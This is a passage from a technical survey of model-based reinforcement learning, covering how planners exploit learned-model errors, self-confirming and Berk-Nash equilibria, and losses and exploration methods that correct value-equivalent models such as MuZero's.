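3. Starting the comparison partway through a trajectory doesn't help. The real state at that point is the one that the false model reaches after choosing only left, so the model correctly predicts 0 if all the remaining choices are right.
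4. If the sequence is missing from the data, the true and false models both have a loss of exactly zero, and training has no basis for preferring the true one.
5. A planner that uses the false model chooses right 20 times, expecting 100. It gets 0, when it could have earned 1 by choosing left at the end.

The state-action coverage is still good enough for likelihood training, which scores the predicted next state as well as the reward. After the first choice of right, the false model predicts a state that records a right, but the agent arrives in the same state as after a left. The false model gives that outcome zero probability, so it gets the worst possible likelihood score. A single trajectory exposes the error unless its first 19 choices are all left, which happens about once in 524,000 trajectories.

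Jiang considers it reasonable to object to calling the coverage good when most of the false model's states never occur in reality, but gives two replies. First, likelihood training succeeds with the same data. Second, a latent model could make the same mistake without inventing any real states, because its latent state could record the imagined actions while the real environment remained a simple chain. The diverging paths that de Vries and colleagues found show that MuZero's latent predictions have this kind of freedom. A self-prediction loss would remove some of it, at least if the encoder cannot also record past actions.

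This worst-case example proves that the reward loss offers no guarantee based on state-action coverage, but not that a neural network would learn this false model. Networks often extend simple patterns from their data, and "only the last choice matters" is a simpler pattern than the one with the exception.

### Why planners find overrated plans

If the false model were used only to evaluate the coin-tossing policy, its error would hardly matter. The model would add 100 to the return of a sequence that the policy produces with a chance of one in a million, which changes the policy's estimated value by about 0.0001. But a planner compares untried plans and picks the one with the highest predicted return, so one overrated sequence is enough to determine what the agent does.

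This happens even if the model's errors average out to zero. Suppose there are ten plans, all truly worth 0, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted value will be about 1.5 on average, and with 1,000 plans it rises to about 3.2. A wider search therefore finds larger errors when the model is inaccurate, even though it would find better plans with an accurate model.

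The bound by You and colleagues limits the damage to twice the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the candidates. The finer version of their bound depends on only two of those gaps. Let $e(u)=\hat D(u)-D(u)$ be the predicted cost of plan $u$ minus its true cost. For the chosen plan $\hat u$ and the best plan $u^\star$,

$$D(\hat u)-D(u^\star)\;\le\;e(u^\star)-e(\hat u)$$

In Jiang's example, where cost is minus the reward, the best plan has no error and the chosen plan has an error of −100. The bound is therefore 100, but the agent loses only 1 because no plan truly earns more than 1. The size of an overestimate alone therefore does not measure the harm it causes.

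To test whether planning outside the region covered by the data causes such losses, You and colleagues built artificial control systems in which they could vary one condition at a time. The planner lost nothing when its plans stayed within that region or when the system was linear. When plans could leave the region and the system was nonlinear, tripling the strength of the nonlinearity raised the average loss from 0.61 to 11.9. Their more detailed bound gave upper limits of 20.5 and 564 for these two losses, so it is far too loose to predict them.

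*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. For example, a model that values the robot's ramp at 3 and the aisle at 6.2 is exploitable, since the ramp is really worth 7. The paper proves that, for large sets of policies that choose actions at random, practically every imperfect model is exploitable. The exceptions are models that rank all the policies correctly and models that give all of them the same value. A model can still be exploitable when the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies.

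The theorem shows only that a reversed pair of policies exists. The two policies could be almost equally good, or the planner might never evaluate them. The paper therefore also defines a weaker form of exploitation that tolerates small errors, and derives a planning horizon within which a model can avoid it.

Measurements from trained systems are less clear than the theory. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested several planners on a simulated navigation task. The executed plans earned about 2 less than predicted when the planners looked 10 steps ahead, and about 2.5 less at 30 steps. Some optimism was expected because the value function was deliberately fitted towards the better outcomes in the data. The paper found no evidence that a planner combining random sampling with gradient-based refinement exploited the model more than sampling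 alone did.

A more accurate model does not always make planning more useful. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that random search can fail even with perfect models and values, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. In its experiments, adding a planner to the MR.Q agent made performance worse, although MR.Q's model was more accurate than that of TD-MPC2, an agent that benefits from planning. Using the planner to collect data also caused the value network to overestimate values, so some failures that seem to come from the planner exploiting model errors may come from it exploiting errors in the value network.

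### A planner that relies less on any single prediction

Evers and colleagues changed the TD-MPC planner to make it less sensitive to these errors. They started from BMPC, a TD-MPC variant that trains its policy network to imitate the planner's choices, so if the planner exploits a model error, the policy can learn the resulting action.

Their first change affects how the planner scores a sequence of actions. Instead of scoring only the full sequence, the planner stops after each step in turn and averages the results:

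$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\,\hat r(z^k,a^k)+\gamma^h\,\hat v(z^h)\Big]$$

With $H=6$, the first predicted reward counts in all six estimates and the sixth in only one, so errors in later predictions have less influence. The average no longer estimates the whole plan's return, because each value $\hat v(z^h)$ assumes that the agent abandons the plan after $h$ steps and follows its policy. The planner therefore favors sequences that would still be good if the agent switched to its policy partway through. This could lower the score of a plan whose reward comes only at the end.

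The second change replaces the single dynamics network with four and averages their estimates. The reward and value networks train on latent states from all four. Evers and colleagues believe this is the first such ensemble in a value-equivalent system. Adding only the ensemble to BMPC raised performance over the course of training by 10% with two networks, 22% with four and 33% with eight.

An ensemble works best when its members make different errors. The four networks have different starting parameters but train on the same recorded sequences. If those sequences leave out an action, all four can be wrong about it in the same direction.

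The third change Evers and colleagues make is to penalize plans whose return estimates disagree when they rerun the planner on stored states to produce new targets for the policy. Four dynamics networks and two value networks give eight estimates of each plan's return. The plan's score is the average of these estimates minus ten times the estimated standard error of that average, or about 3.5 times the spread of the eight estimates. For example, a plan with an average of 8 and a spread of 1 scores about 4.5, while a plan with an average of 6 and a spread of 0.1 scores higher, at about 5.6.

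The complete system, EfficientTDMPC, reached BMPC's final overall performance with 57% fewer environment steps. The tests were on 14 tasks for a simulated humanoid robot with hands and 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control problems. Training took almost the same time per step, because Evers and colleagues also cut the number of plans the system evaluates when it recomputes targets.

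Using 512 recorded states, Evers and colleagues compared how much different planners appeared to improve on the policy's own action. They report that averaging over the ensemble reduced the exploitation of errors in single networks. This is more direct evidence of reduced exploitation than faster learning is, since averaging can also speed up learning by reducing ordinary noise.

The penalty helped on tasks that can end early, for instance when the robot falls, but not on tasks that always run for a fixed time. Evers and colleagues therefore use it only on tasks that can end early, but they have not tested this rule on other benchmarks. The penalty can also be too large. On a walking task, a multiplier of 30 did worse than 10, though still better than no penalty.

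An action can be good even when the agent is uncertain about it. If the robot's eight estimates for the ramp disagree because it has seldom tried the ramp, the penalty makes the ramp look worse, even though it is the better route. EfficientTDMPC leaves the penalty out when it chooses actions in the environment, so the agent can still try a plan that its networks disagree about and record what happens.

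## How a wrong model and a policy can keep each other in place

If an agent never tries the actions its model undervalues, the model's errors can persist indefinitely, as with the delivery robot that never takes the ramp. Economists have studied the same pattern among people who play a game repeatedly and learn only from what they see.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other players' actual strategies. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, weakened this requirement. Each player's strategy must be a best reply to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs must be correct about the situations that arise when everyone follows their strategy (the path of play). Beliefs about other situations can be wrong, and the players never see anything that contradicts them, however often they repeat the game.

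Suppose a worker wants a pay rise but believes the manager would refuse and resent the request. The worker never asks, and so never gets evidence about whether the belief is true. If the manager would in fact agree, the two strategies form a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) gives two conditions under which the two concepts coincide: players see their own payoffs, and what they learn about others does not depend on their own action. An agent with a learned model usually sees its rewards, but it learns where an action leads only by taking it.

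### Learners whose models exclude the truth

A model of limited capacity may be unable to match the environment even on the path of play. For such learners, Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, replace correct beliefs with the best available fit. The strategy must still be optimal given the belief, but the belief only has to be among the closest to the truth that the learner's class of models allows. For a single decision-maker who faces the same choice repeatedly, the distance is

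$$K(\pi,\theta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|a)\,\big\|\,\tilde p_\theta(\cdot|a)\big)$$

where $\theta$ selects a model from the class, $p(\cdot|a)$ is the true distribution of outcomes after action $a$, and $\tilde p_\theta(\cdot|a)$ is the model's. An action that the policy never takes has a weight of zero, so a model can be wrong about it at no cost. Minimising $K$ is the same as maximising the expected log-likelihood of the data that the policy produces. Berk-Nash equilibrium therefore describes likelihood training on an agent's own data.

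One of their examples is a seller who can charge 2 or 10 and doesn't know how demand depends on price. The seller assumes that average sales at price $p$ are $a-bp$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. Matching the true average sales at both prices would require $a=42$ and $b=4$, which the seller has ruled out.

If the seller always charged 2, the best-fitting demand line would be $40-3p$. This line is right at 2 but predicts a revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so the seller would switch to 10. If the seller always charged 10, every line that fits would predict more revenue at 2. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other, and believes that demand follows the line $40-\tfrac{10}{3}p$.

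| Price | True average sales | Believed average sales | True revenue | Believed revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 33.3 | 68 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.7 | 20 | 66.7 |

The seller tries both prices forever and still believes that they are equally good. More experimentation can therefore correct a self-confirming belief but may not correct one that comes from too narrow a class of models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls this the usual case for world models, since the class of models a neural network can represent rarely contains the true dynamics. It also claims that the agent's data never contradict the wrong model, which is too strong, because the seller's belief is off by 0.7 even at the usual price. The seller keeps this belief because no permitted belief fits better.

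Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extend the idea to decisions that affect later states. In one example, a worker doesn't realise that layoffs are more common when new jobs are scarce. The worker becomes too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages that are too low. Esponda and Pouzo also define a stricter equilibrium that keeps only behaviour robust to experimentation.

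These learners don't account for the possibility that their whole class of models is wrong, but the players Formenti studies do. Each player starts with a set of conjectures and judges an action partly by how badly it could turn out under other distributions, with a penalty that gives less weight to distributions further from the conjectures.

This caution can protect a player from a bad model, but it can also stop the player from trying a good action. Suppose a familiar action reliably gives a payoff of 1 and the player's best guess for an untried one is 1.5. If doubt about the models lowers that guess to 0.5, the player stays with the familiar action. Formenti gives a counterexample to the claim that more caution always allows more self-confirming outcomes. The claim does hold if players observe their payoffs and the penalty depends only on differences that their feedback could reveal.

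### Two conditions for an agent with a learned model

For an agent that plans with a learned model $\tilde M$ in a real environment $M$, self-confirmation comes down to two conditions on the model and the policy $\pi$:

- **Optimality in the model:** no other policy has a higher value in $\tilde M$ than $\pi$.
- **No loss on its own data:** $\tilde M$ has zero training loss on the data that $\pi$ produces. (If outcomes involve chance, the loss only has to be as low as possible.)

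When both conditions hold, retraining does not change the model and planning does not change the policy. Neither condition requires $\pi$ to perform well in the real environment.

A model that is value-equivalent only for the current policy meets the condition on the loss by design, because it only has to give that policy its true value. Grimm and colleagues showed that a planner can miss the best policy if a designer removes it from the set of policies the model must match. In the training loop, the agent's own behaviour, rather than a designer, removes the best policy from that set.

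The two conditions also determine which errors can last. If the model gives $\pi$ its true value and some other policy $\pi'$ is really better, then

$$J_{\tilde M}(\pi')\;\le\;J_{\tilde M}(\pi)\;=\;J_M(\pi)\;<\;J_M(\pi')$$

so the model must undervalue $\pi'$. Overvaluing an alternative cannot last in the same way. If the model valued it above $\pi$, the planner would choose it, and the agent would find out what it is really worth.

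*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) uses this kind of correction to explain results with DreamerV3, a likelihood-trained system. An agent that collects its own data visits the regions where its model predicts high reward, and the new data improve the model there. An agent trained on another agent's recordings never gets this feedback, so its policy drifts towards the model's mistakes.

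### An untried action that pays 3

Suppose each episode consists of one choice between two actions. The known action gives a reward of 1. The untried action would give 3, but the model predicts 0. The agent always takes the action with the higher predicted reward and retrains the model after every 1,000 episodes.

1. **First round.** The model predicts 1 for the known action and 0 for the other, so the agent takes the known action 1,000 times and earns 1,000. The loss compares the prediction of 1 with a reward of 1 each time and is zero, so retraining changes nothing.
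2. **Second round.** The agent faces the same predictions and makes the same choice. The dataset now has 2,000 records, all of the known action, and the loss is still zero.
3. **Tenth round.** The dataset has 10,000 records and the model fits every one of them perfectly. The agent has earned 10,000 and could have earned 30,000.

If the model had initially predicted 5 for the untried action, the agent would have tried it in the first episode. Retraining would have lowered the prediction to 3, and the agent would have kept taking the better action.

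The example assumes that the model stores a separate number for each action. In a neural network, the two predictions share parameters, so training on one can change the other. That change could happen to make the agent try the other action, but the loss doesn't push the second prediction towards 3.

Suppose the agent takes the untried action at random in 1% of episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, it tries the action 10 times on average. The chance that it never does is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%, so the first round almost certainly reveals the error. If the agent instead picks randomly between the two actions in 1% of episodes, it tries the untried one only 5 times on average, but the chance that it never does is still below 1%.

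Random exploration works so well here because a single unusual action is enough. The table gives the figures for a reward that appears only after several unusual actions in a row, each taken with a 1% chance.

| Unusual actions needed in a row | Expected discoveries in 1,000 episodes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.996% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Random rewards also make discovery harder. If the untried action gives a reward of 30 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, its average is still 3, but most trials seem to confirm the prediction of 0. With 1% exploration, there is a 37% chance that this action yields no reward in 1,000 episodes.

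A simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* shows how slowly random actions can repair a model. A Dyna agent learned a maze with one gap in a wall, and after 1,000 steps the gap moved to the other end. The agent chose a random action 10% of the time and practised 50 times in its model for every real step. It reached the goal about 42 times in the first 1,000 steps but about 10 times in the next 2,000. This agent had an advantage over the one in the two-action example, because its usual route stopped working and its new data contradicted the model.

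### Where the analogy is loose

A value-equivalent model can be wrong about things the agent sees all the time. In Grimm and colleagues' tram example, a model in which the tram never moves gives every stop its correct value, but the first real trip contradicts it. Self-confirming equilibrium does not allow such errors. Its standard version assumes that players observe how each play of the game ends, and requires their beliefs to be consistent with what they observe (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2015).

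Versions of the concept with limited feedback fit better. In Formenti's framework, each player receives a message that may reveal only part of what happened, and a conjecture survives if it predicts the messages correctly. If the message were only the discounted total of the rewards, the model with the motionless tram would survive. Formenti proves that making feedback less informative can add self-confirming outcomes but never remove them. By analogy, a loss that counts only errors in value can leave more wrong models in place than likelihood training does with the same data.

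A player in the economic theory never receives the missing information, but an agent's recordings usually contain full observations that a value-aware loss leaves unused. Engineers could find the model's error about the motionless tram by checking the model against those recordings, without any new trials. This check would not help with the untried action, because the recordings don't show what that action does.

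Several features of real training also weaken the trap:

- **Replay of old data.** Suppose the agent tried the neglected action once, early in training. As long as that record stays in the dataset, predicting 0 for the action has a squared error of 9, so the model no longer has zero loss. The protection ends if newer records replace the old one, and reanalysis cannot restore it.
- **Changing policies.** A self-confirming pair is a resting point, and an agent in training may not be at rest. Each change in its policy can bring new data. This protection probably fades as the agent's behaviour becomes more predictable.
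- **Noise in the search.** MuZero adds random noise to the policy prior at the root of its search tree and picks actions partly at random during training. It therefore sometimes takes a neglected action, though much less often once the temperature has fallen.

The two conditions therefore describe MuZero poorly early in training, when its behaviour is varied and its dataset includes many kinds of play. They fit better late in training, especially for good outcomes that need several unusual actions in a row.

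### Is the loss to blame?

Defenders of value-aware training can reply that the trap comes from how the agent gathers data. In the two-action example, the dataset contains no record of the untried action, so a model trained with a likelihood loss would learn nothing about it either. Esponda and Pouzo's seller learns by likelihood and still ends up with a false belief.

Schaab and Scheidegger (2026), in *Equilibrium World Models*, provide evidence from a setting where the model is correct, using neural networks to solve economic models whose equations are known exactly. The usual method checks a candidate solution only in the states that the solution leads to, so they call its results self-confirming. In a small growth model with rare disasters, checking a wider range of states reduced the errors in disasters by about a factor of ten. Nearly all of this gain remained when they widened the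 range but left out their method's learned component. However, they could generate disaster states from known equations, while a robot has to visit unfamiliar states or rely on a model that may be wrong about them.

The reply is correct about the two-action example, where no loss could help. But experiments with value-aware training and different kinds of exploration suggest that the choice of loss sometimes matters elsewhere.

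### Value-targeted regression with optimism

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020) asked whether an agent can learn to act well if it judges models only by how well they predict values. Their loss is almost the same as IterVAML's. The main difference is that each transition keeps the value function from the episode in which the agent recorded it.

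Their agent explores by optimism. It repeats four steps:

1. Find the model with the lowest value-targeted loss on all the data so far.
2. Keep every other model whose predicted values on the recorded transitions are close to that model's.
3. Among the models kept, pick the one that promises the highest achievable value, and compute its best policy.
4. Follow this policy for one episode and add the new transitions to the data.

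In the two-action example, the data say nothing about the untried action, so the agent keeps models that put its reward anywhere in the permitted range. If the range goes up to 5, the agent picks a model that predicts 5 and tries the action. (Ayoub and colleagues assume known rewards and unknown transitions, but say that the extension to unknown rewards is easy.)

The agent escapes this trap because it now chooses the model with the highest predicted value, along with the best policy for that model. As long as the true environment is among the models kept, this predicted value is at least as high as the best value achievable in reality. If the agent's data then confirm the prediction, its policy earns that value and must be optimal; otherwise, the agent discards the model.

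The formal guarantee concerns regret, the total reward that the agent loses compared with always following the best policy. Suppose the environment is a weighted mixture of $d$ known models, with unknown weights. Over $T$ steps, in episodes of length $H$, the regret is at most of the order of

$$d\sqrt{H^3T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore tends to zero, and four times as many episodes roughly halve the bound on it. The number of states and actions doesn't appear. Ayoub and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order $\sqrt{HdT}$ in the worst case, which is smaller by a factor of $H\sqrt d$.

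The proof assumes that the true environment belongs to the agent's family of models, so it does not apply to learners like Esponda and Pouzo's seller. Finding the most favourable model is also computationally intractable in general.

Ayoub and colleagues tested the method on RiverSwim, a chain of three to five states. Swimming left with the current always works and leads to a small reward. Swimming right against the current often fails, but the far end has a large reward. They combined two ways of fitting the model (value targets and ordinary counts of next states) with two ways of exploring (optimism and 1% random actions).

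Value targets did better than counts with optimism but worse with random actions. For every method except value targets with optimism, 100,000 episodes were barely enough to learn a good policy. The loss therefore matters when exploration is poor. A plausible reason is that counting records every move, while a value-aware loss doesn't train the model to distinguish between two next states with the same current value estimate.

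MuZero performed very well on many games without optimistic exploration. Ayoub and colleagues see no contradiction, because some environments don't require such exploration. MuZero's score of zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are hard to reach, is consistent with this view.

### Value-equivalent sampling

*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) builds on posterior sampling, which uses random sampling instead of optimism. The agent starts with a probability for each possible environment. Before each episode, it draws one environment according to these probabilities and follows the policy that would be best there. After the episode, it updates the probabilities with what it observed.

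If the agent gives a 20% probability to the untried action yielding a reward of 3 and 80% to it yielding 0, it tries the action in about one episode out of five, and a single trial reveals which reward is correct. The chance that it still hasn't tried the action after ten episodes is about 11%.

In a complicated environment, this method keeps exploring until it has learned everything, including details that hardly affect reward. Arumugam and Van Roy give the example of an environment with many parts, where rewards in the $n$-th part are at most $1/n$. Their agent draws an environment, replaces it with a simpler, approximately value-equivalent one, and acts on that. It uses the compression that keeps the least information while holding the expected squared error in the Bellman updates within a tolerance $D$.

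Over $K$ episodes of length $H$, with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,K\,\mathcal R(D)}\;+\;2KH\sqrt D$$

Here $\mathcal R(D)$ is the amount of information about the environment that the simpler model must keep at the start of learning, and $\bar\Gamma$ limits the squared loss in an episode relative to the information the agent gains from it. A higher tolerance $D$ lowers the first term because the agent has less to learn, but it raises the second, which is the loss from using a simplified model. With $H=10$ and $D=0.0001$, the second term allows a loss of 0.2 per episode, out of a possible reward of 10, however long the agent trains.

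The guarantee requires approximate value equivalence for all deterministic policies and their value functions. It also assumes that the same $\bar\Gamma$ holds in every episode, and Arumugam and Van Roy leave the proof of this to future work. In a second version, the simpler model only has to match the value of each action under the best policy. For small environments that the agent can represent as a table, this version gives a better bound when there are many more states than steps in an episode.

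Both bounds are averages over the environments that the agent initially considers possible. If the agent assigns zero probability to the untried action yielding a reward above 1, it never draws an environment in which that action is best, and it can stay with the known action forever.

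## Other goals, and training signals that widen a model's accuracy

Exploration can correct a model's errors about the reward the agent is pursuing, but it doesn't prepare the model for a different reward. In the A-B-C example, the model that always predicts B gives the action exactly the right value when the goal makes the three states worth 0, 5 and 10. When a second goal makes them worth 0, 0 and 10, the model gives the action a value of 0, although the true value is 5. An agent planning with this model would choose even a tiny guaranteed reward over the action.

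Attaching a new reward function to the old model does not help, because the model still predicts B and never C. Latent models such as MuZero may also give two situations the same latent state if they have always required the same predictions. If a new goal depends on the difference between them, as when the colour bit in the gridworld came to separate the goal from the hazard, no function of that latent state can distinguish them.

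### New levels and new rewards

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested how well MuZero handles two kinds of change. In the first, the agent plays new levels of a game, with different maps and backgrounds but the same rules and rewards. In the second, the surroundings stay the same and the reward changes, for example from picking up an object to pushing it.

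The tests on new levels used Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games that generate their levels automatically. Agents trained on 500 levels of each game, then played unseen ones. MuZero beat a control agent that had the same network design and replay method but no model. It improved further with a contrastive loss, which trains the model to recognise whether a later frame could follow from the current one. Plain MuZero passed the best earlier methods after 30 million frames, although those methods had trained on 200 million. Agents trained with the added losses also needed fewer distinct levels to do well.

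Anand and colleagues tested transfer to new rewards on Meta-World, a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. MuZero again beat the control on the 45 training tasks. Planning and the added losses helped less on the held-out tasks, and they concluded that transfer to new rewards may need different methods.

This is what one would expect from a model trained on reward and value. A new level rewards the same things as the old ones, so the details the model has learned to keep still matter, but a new task may reward something the model ignores. The experiment doesn't prove that the model caused the problem, though, because MuZero's policy prior and value network were also trained on the old tasks. The added losses should also have made the model keep more detail, but they did not solve the problem.

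### Values of past policies

Training a model to predict the values of more policies places more constraints on it. The version of MuZero that Grimm and colleagues tested on Atari kept 128 past policies and their value functions, adding a new pair every 50 updates. It stored only the final layers of the network, which turn a latent state into action probabilities and a value. The model then had to predict latent states from which the current value function and all the stored ones gave the right values.

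The recorded rewards came from the current policy, so they do not directly measure what an older policy would have earned. Grimm and colleagues corrected for this with V-trace, a standard method that gives recorded steps less weight when the older policy would have been unlikely to take them.

The mean score over three runs rose in 32 of the 57 games, fell in 21 and stayed the same in four. A test on the per-game scores gave p = 0.044, just inside the usual threshold of 0.05. Some of the changes were large in both directions:

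| Game | MuZero | With past policies |
|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 151,639 | 571,829 |
| Seaquest | 27,530 | 141,725 |
| Wizard of Wor | 79,425 | 54,093 |
| Robotank | 53 | 25 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 |

Tuning and the full evaluation together took about 35,000 device-hours on Google's TPU chips. This total includes the baseline runs, so it is not the extra compute needed for the added loss.

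The gain may be small because the added loss still unrolls the model along the recorded actions. If the delivery robot now always takes the aisle, storing an old policy that took the ramp does not train the model's prediction for the ramp. All the stored policies were also trained to maximize the same game score, so the test gives no evidence about new rewards.

### Predicting the next latent state

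EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 both use a self-prediction loss, which steadies training by keeping predicted latent states close to real ones. This loss also gives the model something to learn before the agent has useful value estimates. When reward is rare, the value network may predict nearly zero everywhere for a long time. A value-aware loss is then small whatever the model predicts, so it provides almost no guidance, while the self-prediction loss penalises wrong predictions from the first recorded transition on. Voelcker and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason why self-prediction losses help when rewards are sparse.

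In the same group's earlier experiments, IterVAML diverged without a latent state and a self-prediction loss. This paper reports that, with a newer design, IterVAML trained stably without the self-prediction loss. On the humanoid tasks, however, it still needed the loss to achieve more than trivial performance, so the loss helped with more than stability.

How much detail the loss adds depends on the encoder. If the delivery robot's encoder keeps the lighting, the model has to predict it, even though no value depends on it; otherwise, the model can ignore it. An encoder that gave every observation the same latent state would make self-prediction perfect but useless. Training helps prevent this by treating the encoding of the next observation as a fixed target, so the encoder cannot lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. The reward and value losses also penalise an encoder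 that merges situations with different values. Neither safeguard makes the encoder keep details that only a future task will need.

Voelcker and colleagues (2023) leave for future work finding a stabilising loss that does not bias the model when outcomes involve chance.

### Reconstructing observations

Reconstructing observations with a decoder trains the encoder directly. The Dreamer agents train their latent state to contain enough information to rebuild the observation, including details that don't affect reward. When Anand and colleagues added reconstruction to MuZero, they also penalised the largest error on any single pixel, so that the decoder had to reconstruct the hard parts of an image too.

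In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) measured which details a model learns from reconstruction. The experiments used DreamerV3-style models and artificial environments whose relevant quantities were known. Once the models were trained, a linear readout was used to predict those quantities from the latent state. Its score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0 for none.

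In one environment, four relevant quantities were visible in every frame, and reconstruction alone was enough for the latent state to hold all four. With a single value target added to reconstruction, the agent always earned at least 90% of the return of an agent trained on a full family of values.

The images in a second environment contained four slowly changing quantities, but a more conspicuous distraction dominated them. A linear readout of the images scored about 0.85, so the information about the quantities was present. The latent state scored only 0.10 when the model was trained with reconstruction and a single value target, but 0.77 when it was trained with a target for each of the four quantities.

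Training a model to reconstruct its observations can thus devote its capacity to whatever varies most, which is the original objection to likelihood training. A related experiment shows that learning an important detail may barely lower the training loss. The environment had a hidden coefficient that a model could infer only by comparing many successive frames, as one infers friction from how things slide. Using the coefficient would have lowered the loss for predicting the next observation by about 0.3%. The readout could not recover it from any of the five models trained on prediction alone.

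Vakalis then added the coefficient as an explicit target. One of two runs learned it, with a score of 0.78. The other memorised its training episodes, and learned the coefficient only when the new target had ten times the weight. This fix also requires knowing that the coefficient exists. Vakalis calls this experiment exploratory, and it covers one environment.

Reconstruction had little effect in MuZero in tests by Hamrick et al. and Guei et al. Those tests kept the original reward, so they would not show a benefit for other goals.

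### Making the model and the values agree

Each of the losses so far compares a prediction with recorded data. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, added one that needs no further data. It lets the model imagine a sequence of states and checks whether the agent's own predictions fit together along the way:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(\hat r(z^k,a^k)+\gamma\,\hat v(z^{k+1})-\hat v(z^k)\big)^2$$

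A model and value function are self-consistent if the value of each state equals the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state, on average over the policy's actions. The true environment and the policy's true value function satisfy this condition, but so do a model that predicts no reward anywhere and a value function that is zero everywhere. Farquhar and colleagues therefore always combine the self-consistency loss with training on real data.

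They compared three versions, which differ in what training may adjust.

- **Residual:** training adjusts everything in the formula. This did badly with neural networks, and Farquhar and colleagues suspect that it drifted towards trivial solutions like the one with no reward.
- **Direct:** training treats $\hat r(z^k,a^k)+\gamma\hat v(z^{k+1})$ as a fixed target and changes only $\hat v(z^k)$. Since the model produced $z^k$, this adjusts the model's transitions as well as the value function, but leaves the reward prediction alone.
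- **Reverse:** training holds $\hat v(z^k)$ fixed and adjusts the rest. This helped on some games but slowed learning in small problems where the task was to evaluate a fixed policy.

The direct version worked best. It sped up learning in all but one of six test environments (five Atari games and Sokoban) when added to Muesli, a relative of MuZero that looks only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues report a modest improvement in the median score across all 57 Atari games. On a small Go board, the agent also won more often against the program Pachi, with or without tree search at test time.

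The benefit of self-consistency depended on imagining new action sequences sampled from the agent's policy. The agent did considerably worse when it replayed the recorded actions through the model instead. This makes self-consistency the only loss in this group that changes predictions for actions the agent did not take. It requires extra computation, and in most environments the gain levelled off at one imagined sequence per recorded state.

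Farquhar and colleagues tried a simpler use of imagined data, pairing a value-equivalent latent model with ordinary Dyna, which updates only the value function. They believed nobody had tried this combination before. It consistently made the agent worse, although Dyna-style training had worked on Atari with models trained by likelihood. A possible explanation is that the model's latent states are reliable only along familiar action sequences, so the value function learned from errors.

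Because the loss does not compare predictions with what happens in the environment, it can also spread an error from the model's reward prediction to the value function. Suppose the delivery robot's value network correctly assigns a value of 7 to the foot of the ramp, while the model wrongly predicts a reward of 3 for driving up it. The direct update lowers the 7 towards the 3, and once the two numbers agree, the loss is zero. If the robot never takes the ramp, no recorded reward will correct them.

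Farquhar and colleagues saw signs of this in small problems where they corrupted the starting estimates. As they added noise to the initial reward model, self-consistent training lost effectiveness faster than Dyna. Bad rewards can damage only the values in Dyna, but in self-consistent training they can also damage the transition model, which then damages the values further. Starting from poor value estimates, self-consistency tended to recover slightly faster than Dyna, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that some starting points could produce errors that reinforce themselves.

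### How many goals determine the dynamics

Could a model trained only on values end up with the true dynamics if it had to serve enough goals? Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, answer a closely related question about agents that have no explicit model. Such an agent stores action-values, meaning the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following its policy. For a goal $g$ with reward $r_g$, the action-values satisfy

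$$Q_g(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\big[r_g(s')+\gamma\,v_g(s')\big]$$

An agent normally learns $Q_g$ from experience of $p$. Letcher and colleagues instead treat $Q_g$, $r_g$ and the policy as known and solve for $p$. Each goal gives one equation for each state and action.

For the A-B-C action, the two goals described earlier supply enough equations to leave only the true probabilities. The number of goals required in a finite environment depends on how much chance is involved:

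| What is known about the environment | Goals that suffice |
|---|---|
| Each action has a single outcome | 1 |
| Each action has at most $N$ known possible outcomes | $N-1$ |
| Each action has at most $N$ possible outcomes, not known in advance | $2N-1$ |
| Any state may follow any action | As many as there are states |

These counts hold for almost any choice of reward functions, but ordinary ones can be exceptions. In a maze where only the exit gives a reward, all squares at the same distance from the exit have the same best achievable value, so this value doesn't show which of them an action leads to. Adding a little random noise to the rewards breaks such ties, but the action-values must then be accurate enough to capture the differences it creates.

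The first row also requires knowing that the environment is deterministic. In the A-B-C example, someone who wrongly assumed determinism would see an action-value of 5, notice that B is worth 5, and conclude that the action always leads to B.

Adding more policies cannot always replace adding more goals. Suppose A, B and C are dead ends where the agent stays forever, earning 0, 0.5 and 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth 0, 5 and 10 under every policy, because the agent's actions there have no effect. Changing the discount factor multiplies all three values by the same number, so the model that always predicts B gives the right value for every policy and every discount factor. Letcher and colleagues prove that environments like this, where one reward function is never enough, exist for every number of states from four up. Even a model that meets Grimm and colleagues'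 condition for all policies can therefore fail when the reward changes.

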